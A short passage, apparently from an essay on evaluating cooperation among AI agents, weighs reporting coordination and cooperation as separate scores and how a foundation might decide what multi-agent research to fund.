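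Reporting coordination and cooperation separately avoids both problems, but researchers then have to know what the agents stand to gain. With real agents they often have to guess, which is why the lake example gets only a "probably". The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes also don't fit neatly into either category. Evaluators could get around this by reporting, for each test, whether an agent could gain by letting a partner down, whether the partners preferred different agreements, and whether anyone outside the group stood to lose.

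This seems the best of the three for evaluation, where a misleading score can do damage and a second column is easy to add, but it doesn't settle what a charity should fund. The Foundation can accept that miscoordination is a failure of cooperation, as Hammond, its research director, and his colleagues do, and still spend most of its money elsewhere. To decide what to fund, it needs to know who else would pay for the work. Nobody else may pay for a protocol between rival companies, even though none of their agents is tempted to cheat.
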